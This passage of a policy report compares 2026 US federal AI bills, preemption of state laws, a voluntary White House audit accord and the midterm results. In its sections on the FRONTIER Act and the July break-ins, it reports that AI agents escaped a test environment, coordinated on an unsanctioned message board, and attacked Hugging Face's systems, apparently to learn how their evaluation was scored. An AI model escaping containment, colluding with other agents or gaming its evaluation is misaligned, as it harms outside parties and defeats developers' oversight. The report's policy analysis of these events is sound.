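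Other critics changed their minds. King reports that Bullock, who had judged the June draft "net-negative as written", called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". King also quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who found the bill "meaningfully better" than its predecessor. Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft's limit on state law, endorsed the new bill. Trahan said her office had worked with the group to address its concerns, according to Capitol Releases.

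The table sets the main June criticisms beside the changes that seem to answer them.

| Criticism of the June draft | Change in the FRONTIER Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The ban protects developers of every AI model (state legislators, Bullock) | Ban limited to three subjects | Largely answered |
| Federal law becomes a ceiling (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | Lower reach, but no expiry date | Ceiling remains on those subjects |
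| No one can keep a dangerous model off the market (Demand Progress coalition) | Emergency orders | Answered for the gravest risks |
| Developers can ignore auditors' advice (Bullock) | Fines for late responses; referral to the secretary in an emergency | Partly answered |
| A rich lab without revenue has no duties (Canary Institute) | No revenue floor for basic duties | Partly answered |
| Deception by a model is not a reportable incident (Future of Privacy Forum) | Added to the list | Answered |
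| The audit regime is too aggressive (NetChoice) | Licensed assessments only for very large developers | Partly answered |
| Whistleblower protection is too narrow (Bullock) | Section removed | Worse |

A match in the table does not prove that the criticism caused the change. The Canary Institute published its complaint only two days before it reviewed the finished bill, so the complaint probably came too late to influence it. Still, co-sponsor Scott Peters credited "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates", and the sponsors clearly gave up a good deal on state law. That week's news of an AI system escaping its developer's test environment also helped. Erin Houchin, another co-sponsor, cited it as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors."

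Industry was more reserved. The trade group TechNet welcomed the "continued evolution of the conversation" and promised to keep talking to the sponsors, but stopped short of endorsing the bill. Fathom, which has long campaigned for licensed verifiers, praised the bill as the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification. The Alliance for Secure AI, which opposed the June draft, wrote in Fortune (2026) that lawmakers were "no longer debating AI governance in the abstract."

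## Other federal proposals of 2026 compared

The other federal proposals of 2026 range from the White House's March framework, which would override state laws on both building and using AI, to three frontier AI proposals from November and December that would leave stronger state laws in place. The June draft falls between them in how much state law it would override.

### The White House's March recommendations

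The White House published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence on March 20. The document is four pages long, according to eWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy*.

The framework calls for Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard" and says states should not regulate AI development, burden people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it, or penalize a developer when someone else misuses its model. Its stated reason for the first limit is that development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

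States would keep their general laws, including those on fraud, consumer protection and children. They would also still control data center zoning and their own use of AI, for example in policing and schools.

In his executive order of December 2025, Trump told his advisers not to propose overriding state child-safety protections. The framework's exception for children, however, protects only "generally applicable" laws. A ban on child sexual abuse material applies to everyone, so it would survive even for AI-generated material, but a law written specifically for chatbots might not.

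In return, the framework offers federal rules for AI services that children are likely to use. Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists privacy protections, age verification and tools for parents. The framework also recommends features that reduce the risk of self-harm and sexual exploitation. It proposes no safety plans, audits or incident reports for frontier developers and would leave enforcement to existing agencies. Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) describes this as broad preemption with "light-touch" regulation.

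The phrase "undue burdens" would be hard to apply consistently in a statute. Courts already use a similar test under the Constitution's Commerce Clause, and their rulings are hard to predict. They strike down state laws whose burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds their local benefits. Unless Congress listed the laws it meant, companies and states would have to argue over each one.

### Blackburn's draft and Cruz's bill

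Marsha Blackburn, who had led the effort to remove the 2025 moratorium, released a discussion draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act on March 18, two days before the White House released its framework. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) puts the draft at nearly 300 pages. Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) reports that she had been working on it with the White House.

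The draft would give AI developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm from a product's design. The Federal Trade Commission would set minimum safeguards. The draft also includes Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act, rules on chatbot safety, and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people control over digital copies of their voice and likeness. It would end Section 230, the liability shield for websites. Alston & Bird found that the draft mostly follows the White House's priorities but differs on copyright, developers' liability and Section 230.

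Blackburn promoted her draft as an end to the patchwork of state laws. In her office's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, the head of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, praised it as "a single, constitutional framework". The Authors Guild also welcomed it.

But the section on frontier AI would preempt only state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to a summary issued by Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office in December 2025. Large developers would have to write protocols for managing this risk, publish reports on their models and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. Employees could report critical safety incidents anonymously. The FRONTIER Act makes a similar trade between preemption and federal requirements, but puts a different department in charge.

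Other parts of the package treat state law differently. The NO FAKES Act would displace many state laws on digital copies of people. The Kids Online Safety Act, as Blackburn introduced it in the Senate in 2025, lets states give minors more protection than federal law does. If her package kept that clause, it would override state laws on some subjects while setting only a minimum standard on others.

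Ted Cruz, whose committee drafted the Senate version of the moratorium, took a different approach in his SANDBOX Act of September 2025, which would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal regulations, renewable for up to ten years in total. The bill would not displace state law, so a company with a waiver would still have to follow California's rules.

### The Senate talks in September

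By September Cruz was negotiating a broader bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Courtney Rozen of Reuters reported the terms on September 11, citing two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. No bill text was public three days later, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

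The bill would apply to the most advanced models and would require companies to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, but it was unclear how broadly. The senators were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

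A duty of care would fix one weakness of the June draft by letting a court or regulator find a developer's own safety plan unreasonable. It would also create uncertainty, since nobody yet knows what reasonable care requires when training a frontier model. In its framework, the White House had warned Congress against vague standards and open-ended liability (Crossan, Franco and Serafino 2026, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*), so the administration had grounds to object to this part of the bill.

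Cruz wrote on X that the talks concerned biological and nuclear threats. A bill limited to those would not cover cyberattacks or models that escape their developers' control, the two risks that had caused most of that summer's alarm.

On September 16, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Thune and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, to ask for binding safety standards written by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they wrote that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards." Signatories included Common Sense Media, the Future of Life Institute, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group.

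### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had also been circulating a bill. Politico obtained the confidential text and reported on it on October 16. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass harm, with the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's SB 53. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

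Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine companies and their models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to tell the department. The bill would preempt some state AI laws. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it contained policies the company had advocated since June.

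Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. This is plausible because the list of harms leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons, and a requirement of imminent danger would rule out action against a model whose worst effects might take a year to appear.

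Anthropic also had a legitimate reason to want a defined test. In June, the administration had used export controls against its Fable 5 model, with no published standard for when it could do so. A clear threshold and a right to contest the decision would protect any developer from an arbitrary order. Congress could keep that protection while adding the missing weapons and relaxing the imminence requirement.

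### Three proposals that keep stronger state laws

On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Celeste Maloy (R-UT) and Don Beyer (D-VA) published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. It includes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The three released the text as a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service's *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer Release Discussion Draft Text* (2026).

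Targeted News Service reported that Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on the same day as the SAFE outline, with the full text to follow. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service's *Sen. Schiff Introduces Major AI Safety Package* (2026).

Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare the three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

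The three proposals would test models in different ways. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised bill would rely on independent verification organizations, the private auditors in the June draft. The MONITOR Act would also require federal approval before every release of an advanced model. Trahan's bill is the least demanding because it has no binding federal safety standards.

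The SAFE AI Act also addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The government could require a company to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on development inputs such as computing power. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that officials could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. The June draft has no comparable provision, since its audits concern a model's catastrophic risk rather than how fast a company improves its models.

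Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed outsiders. If a model escaped a test and broke into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did in July, the victim could seek damages from the developer.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, though the emergency powers would begin almost immediately. If Congress had passed it on January 1, 2027, most duties would have started in July 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. The delay would do less harm than the first-year gap in the June draft, because California's safety law would remain in force until then.

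### The proposals beside the June draft

The table leaves out Cruz's SANDBOX Act, which does not limit state law, and Anthropic's draft, which no member of Congress had introduced. The entries for Blackburn's draft describe its frontier AI section and its duty of care.

| Proposal | State laws displaced | For how long | What states keep | Federal duties in return | Who enforces | Can the government stop a release? |
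|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Laws specifically regulating AI model development | Three years | General laws; rules on deployed products | Safety plans, release reports, incident reports, audits | Justice Department; state attorneys general who opt in | No |
| White House framework (March) | Laws on AI development; other AI laws that impose "undue burdens" | No end date | General laws; zoning; states' own use of AI | Child-safety rules; none for frontier developers | Existing agencies | No such power proposed |
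| Blackburn's draft | Rules on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk | No end date | Other AI safety rules | Duty of care; risk protocols; reports on models | Federal Trade Commission sets safeguards; Homeland Security receives reports | Not under these provisions |
| Senate negotiators (September) | State AI laws, scope unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Duty of care to prevent catastrophe | Unclear | Yes, with a challenge in federal court |
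| Revised FRONTIER Act (November) | None that are stronger | Does not apply | Power to exceed federal rules | Outside evaluations; no binding safety standards | Commerce Department | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act (November) | None that are stronger | Does not apply | Power to exceed federal rules | Government tests and standards; liability | Commerce Department | Yes |
| MONITOR Act (December) | None that are stronger | Does not apply | Power to exceed federal rules | Outside evaluations; approval before release | Commerce Department | Yes, by withholding approval |

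The White House wanted to displace the most state law and offered the fewest safety duties in return. The SAFE AI Act has the strictest duties and would still let states go further.

### One chatbot law under three designs

Most of these proposals follow one of three designs. A **broad ceiling**, which the White House wanted, overrides state laws on building AI and many of those on using it. A **ceiling on model development**, as in the June draft, overrides only state laws on building AI. The original FRONTIER Act and Blackburn's frontier section are narrower versions of this second design, limited to catastrophic risk or closely related subjects. A **federal floor**, as in the three proposals of November and December, sets a national minimum that states can add to. The Senate negotiators' bill could become either kind of ceiling, depending on which state laws it overrides.

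Governor Newsom signed California's SB 243 in October 2025. It regulates companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations to meet a user's social needs. As enacted, it requires companies to tell users that the chatbot is an AI if they might otherwise take it for a person, and to have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind that user at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

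The last row of this table is an invented addition to the law.

| Rule | Broad ceiling | Ceiling on model development | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users they are talking to an AI | Might survive as a light burden | Survives | Survives |
| Respond to suicidal thoughts | In doubt | Survives | Survives |
| Remind minors to take breaks | In doubt; federal child-safety rules might replace it | Survives | Survives |
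| Let injured users sue under the chatbot law | In doubt | Survives | Survives |
| Train and test every model before release so that it does not encourage self-harm | Falls | Falls | Survives |

Under the broad ceiling, California could not rely on the exception for general laws, because SB 243 applies only to chatbots. The state would have to show that each of the law's requirements was a reasonable burden. An injured user could still sue under general negligence or product liability rules, but would have to prove that the company was careless or its product defective, not just that it had skipped a required step.

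A development ceiling and a floor have the same effect on every current provision of SB 243 and differ only on the hypothetical training rule. The narrower ceiling in the original FRONTIER Act would probably not preempt even that rule, because the rule concerns self-harm by individual users rather than a catastrophe. Members who mainly want to protect state chatbot laws could therefore accept either design. The choice matters much more for laws like SB 53, which regulate how companies build and test frontier models.

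### The case for a broad ceiling

Most of the laws in the patchwork that companies complain about govern how people use AI. Limiting only laws on AI development would leave nearly all of them in place, so anyone who takes the problem seriously has a reason to prefer the White House's design.

Suppose California requires a break reminder every three hours, a second state every two hours and a third every hour. A company that wants one product for the whole country will send reminders every hour, so the third state will have set the rule for everyone. The company could instead vary the interval by location, but conflicting requirements are harder to manage. If one state required a chatbot company to check identity documents and another restricted collecting them, the company would have to build different sign-up systems.

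This is a good argument for a federal chatbot law, but not for removing state rules before one exists. The White House framework would protect children, but an adult with suicidal thoughts might lose California's safeguard and get no specific federal one to replace it.

### The case for a ceiling on model development

The White House's argument that AI development is inherently interstate supports the June draft's line better than the White House's own, because it gives no reason to displace state rules on local use. When a state regulates a chatbot's interface, the effects can stay mostly within its borders, since a company can show a notice to users in California and leave it out in Ohio. But a company can't realistically train a separate frontier model for each state, so a state that regulates training changes the model that everyone else uses.

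A second advantage is that people can see many of a deployed chatbot's harms locally. A state attorney general can collect complaints from parents and test the product. But checking how a company trained a frontier model takes scarce experts and access to secret records, and a single national body could organize both more easily.

The argument depends on Congress regulating development, which the June draft did only for frontier developers. A development ceiling would be easier to defend if it covered only the models and risks that federal law regulated.

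### The case for a federal floor

A floor limits the damage if the federal system fails. All three floor proposals depend on the Commerce Department, whose leaders could hire too few experts, write weak standards or decline to enforce them. In any of those cases, SB 243 and SB 53 would remain in force. Under a ceiling, states would have to wait for Congress to act again. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states have set higher minimums without waiting for Congress.

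CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills and international rules up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed and that more modest ones, close to what companies already did, became law. The record so far thus gives limited support to the usual worry that some state will pass an extreme law and impose it on the country. The paper describes states as laboratories whose experience could provide a blueprint for federal legislation. Both states and Congress might become bolder as models grow more powerful.

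Under a federal floor, companies would still have to follow stricter state rules. If federal law gave them 72 hours to report an incident and a state gave them 24, they would have to report within 24. A large state's rules for training could become the national standard in practice. Courts would still set aside a state rule that made it impossible to obey federal law, but companies could obey most stricter state rules and federal law at the same time.

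A floor also does not satisfy members of Congress whose main goal is one national standard, and only one of the SAFE AI Act's three sponsors was a Republican. Maloy supported the bill for a different reason, saying it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own." Utah has regulated mental health chatbots since 2025, so a Republican who wants to keep that law has less reason to worry about a floor than about the White House's ceiling.

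## The bill's position after the autumn of 2026

In early December 2026, neither the June draft nor the FRONTIER Act looked likely to pass before the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Voters had already given Democrats control of both chambers, and the White House had obtained promises of outside audits from six AI companies without legislation.

### Where the two texts stand

Nobody introduced the June draft, so no committee received it. Its frontier AI provisions are now in H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which went to two House committees on July 23. In early September, LegiScan still listed only that referral and the original six sponsors. The site's "25% progression" figure refers to the bill's stage in the legislative process, not its chances of passing.

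A later markup of the July text seems unlikely, because Trahan had begun to replace it by November 19, when she summarized a revised version. The main Senate negotiations that autumn concerned a different bill.

It is unclear whether Obernolte supports Trahan's new version, which the release that Targeted News Service carried calls "her updated" act. In July, his office said the bill would create a uniform national standard "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations." The new version would let states keep stronger laws, so it drops much of what Obernolte wanted from the deal.

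Any bill still pending on January 3 lapses. Its sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but the bill gets a new number, cosponsors have to sign on again, and the committees start over. Obernolte's separate bill on CAISI would lose the benefit of its 29–0 committee vote in June. Parts of the June draft would need new dates in any case. For example, its workforce funding starts in fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30.

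### How the break-ins entered the debate

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, which gave the sponsors a concrete example of a danger they had been describing in general terms. The evaluation group METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

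Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors, responded by asking for a September markup and new language on containment, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. Containment means keeping a model inside its test environment. The July text deals with escapes mainly after they happen, through incident reports and emergency orders. A containment rule would apply earlier, for example by requiring a developer to cut a test system off from the internet. Such a rule could have prevented a break-in like the one in July, which fell far below the bill's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

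In September, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer asked for a classified briefing for all senators on how officials were testing powerful models, limiting technology transfers to China and preparing for cyberattacks that use AI (*Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China*, 2026). The administration had still not published its framework for testing models, so most senators probably knew little about how the tests worked.

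On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The June draft's preemption provisions would have left California free to sue under its general laws or for negligence, but would probably have blocked any claim that OpenAI broke a state rule on how to test an unreleased model.

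Within a week of the suit, two plans in Congress included making developers liable for harm. One was the SAFE AI Act outline of November 19. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Schumer for the leadership, published the other on November 23. His plan would hold developers liable for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*). The lawsuit did not necessarily prompt either plan. The three members behind the SAFE AI Act outline would have needed more than three days to negotiate it, and the July attack is enough to explain both plans.

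Van Hollen also cited recent cyber disruptions. If he meant the outages that hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and federal agencies in mid-November, they are weaker evidence than the July attack. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies said there was no evidence that a cyberattack had caused the outages.

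### The White House accord of September 29

President Trump and AI companies signed voluntary commitments on September 29, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *What's In A Name?*), so the accord also covers AI that is not smarter than people.

On December 3, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026).

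The administration has therefore accepted the idea of outside audits, one of the June draft's main proposals, though the audits themselves could be very different from those the draft proposed.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on every large frontier developer, with fines of up to $1 million a day | Binding, with more duties for the largest developers | Voluntary commitments by six companies |
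| Auditor's independence | CAISI must find the auditor independent of the AI industry before licensing it | Independence rules for yearly compliance auditors; a federal license for firms that assess the largest developers | Auditor comes from outside the company; other conditions unclear |
| Who sees the results | CAISI and state attorneys general who opt in | The government, with a summary and redacted copy for the public | Unclear |
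| When companies must hire | Within a year of enactment | At least 90 days after a company qualifies as large; later for licensed assessments | By December 31, 2026 |

The accord's advantage is speed. Even if Congress had passed the June draft on the day of its release, large developers would have had until June 2027 to hire auditors, and Illinois's audit requirement begins in January 2028.

A company that breaks a voluntary commitment doesn't face a fine. If it falsely claims to have kept the commitment, regulators could treat the claim as a deceptive business practice, but a company that openly withdraws would avoid that risk. Developers that did not make the commitments, which may include some of the most careless, have no duty at all. Microsoft and Amazon both build large models, and neither is among the six companies that made them.

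An "outside" auditor is also not necessarily independent. It could earn most of its income from the company it audits, or agree to a fee that depends on a favorable result, an arrangement Illinois bans.

The deadlines are also in an odd order, because the companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due. An auditor hired in December can start by learning how the company works, but cannot yet check its controls against a common standard. If each company and its auditor agree on the scope of the audit before the standards are issued, the six audits may be hard to compare.

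The accord will at least test whether enough auditors exist, since six companies are now looking for them at once. If the companies find capable firms, Congress will have less reason to worry about a shortage, but the case for federal licensing will be stronger if they hire general consultants who mostly review documents.

The accord has no effect on state law, because voluntary commitments cannot override a statute. The six companies still have to follow California's law, and the first requirements of New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on January 1.

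### The annual defense bill

The National Defense Authorization Act was the most plausible way for Congress to pass AI legislation before January. The fiscal 2027 bill had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers still had to agree on a final text.

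It is unclear whether that text will include any limit on state AI laws or any duties for frontier developers. House leaders tried and failed to add preemption to the previous year's defense bill. They have less to offer Democrats this time, because Democrats can wait a few weeks and write their own bill once they hold the majority.

The known requests for AI provisions that autumn were more modest. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress wanted the defense bill to require the Pentagon to protect safety and meet its legal and ethical obligations when it develops military AI. The June draft did not cover this subject, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. The renewal of the cyber threat-sharing law, which business groups had requested, was probably the part of the June draft closest to becoming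 law.

### What the election changed

Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate in November. They will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to the Senate Democratic Caucus's *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026). The Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) noted that their gains included seats in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas, where the party had not won a Senate race in decades.

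AI's part in that result is hard to measure. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of midterm voters rated AI and data centers as at least a major influence on their vote for Congress. But the figure combines two subjects, and many voters may have been thinking about a nearby data center's effect on their electricity bill. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, write that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign. The poll gives members a reason to act on AI, but no guidance on whether to pass audits or limit state laws.

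The new majorities are too small to pass a law on their own. If all 56 Senate Democrats supported a bill, they would need:

60 − 56 = 4 Republicans to end debate

67 − 56 = 11 Republicans to override a veto, if every senator voted

In June, Trahan needed Republican chairmen just to get a hearing, and accepting a limit on state law helped her win Republican partners. From January, House Democrats can pass a bill on their own that leaves stronger state laws in place. To enact it, they will still need a few Republican senators and probably the signature of Trump, who will be president until January 2029 and has sought limits on state AI laws since 2025. They may again have to accept some preemption to win that support. Trahan's November version therefore looks like a stronger opening position for the next negotiation, and it could well move back toward the July text.

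### Who will control the next bill

The election takes power away from several Republicans who might have advanced a bill. Brett Guthrie, who had called the sponsors' proposal a good starting point, will no longer chair House Energy and Commerce because Democrats will control the committee (Keith 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). John Thune and Ted Cruz, who were negotiating the Senate's frontier AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, will lose control of the Senate schedule and the Commerce Committee, respectively.

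The majority party's most senior member on a committee usually becomes its chair. On that basis, Frank Pallone of New Jersey would lead Energy and Commerce, Zoe Lofgren of California the House Science Committee, and Maria Cantwell of Washington the Senate Commerce Committee. Cantwell's appointment would matter a good deal for preemption. She helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, but she also co-wrote the bill that is the basis for part of the June draft's CAISI mandate.

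Some Democrats also want a new committee. On September 29, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee to coordinate AI policy, according to Keith's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (2026). John Hickenlooper of Colorado took up the idea in a November 19 letter to Schumer and Van Hollen. He asked for a "day-one plan" that would support outside evaluation of AI models, and suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement. Van Hollen replied by proposing a joint House-Senate committee and stronger oversight by existing committees.

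A new committee could build in one place the expertise now spread across several panels, but it could also slow legislation down. The Senate would have to create it and choose its members, and bills would still have to go through Cantwell's committee or another one if the new committee lacked the power to approve them. Hickenlooper described it as a complement to existing committees, which suggests he had a mainly investigative body in mind. Separately, Hickok and Rotenberg want public hearings and fault Schumer for doing much of the Senate's AI work in 2023 behind closed doors.

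Schumer remained leader. When he announced the new leadership team on December 3, he did not mention AI or say who would chair the legislative committees. Luján and Adam Schiff received junior posts with no control over which bills reach the floor. Schiff announced his own AI safety bill the same day.

Committees can also act without a new law. K&L Gates' *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) predicts that Democratic control will bring more investigations of private companies. A committee could subpoena OpenAI's records of the July attack, or ask the six companies for the audit reports they commission under the accord. Either step would reveal more than the accord may require, and the president could not veto it.

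### Forecasts of passage

Most forecasts for the June draft were pessimistic from the start. By early December, with a replacement text still to come, the bill had almost no chance of meeting the year-end timetable that Guthrie had set out on July 1.

Expectations for the next Congress are somewhat better. On December 7, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith predicted that the midterms would not end the patchwork of state AI laws but could bring a federal standard. The patchwork could continue alongside a federal standard if Congress sets a minimum and lets states go further, as Trahan's November version would. A law that also stops states from regulating frontier development, as the June draft would have done, seems less likely than it did in the summer because it would have to pass committees led by the party that mostly opposed the draft.
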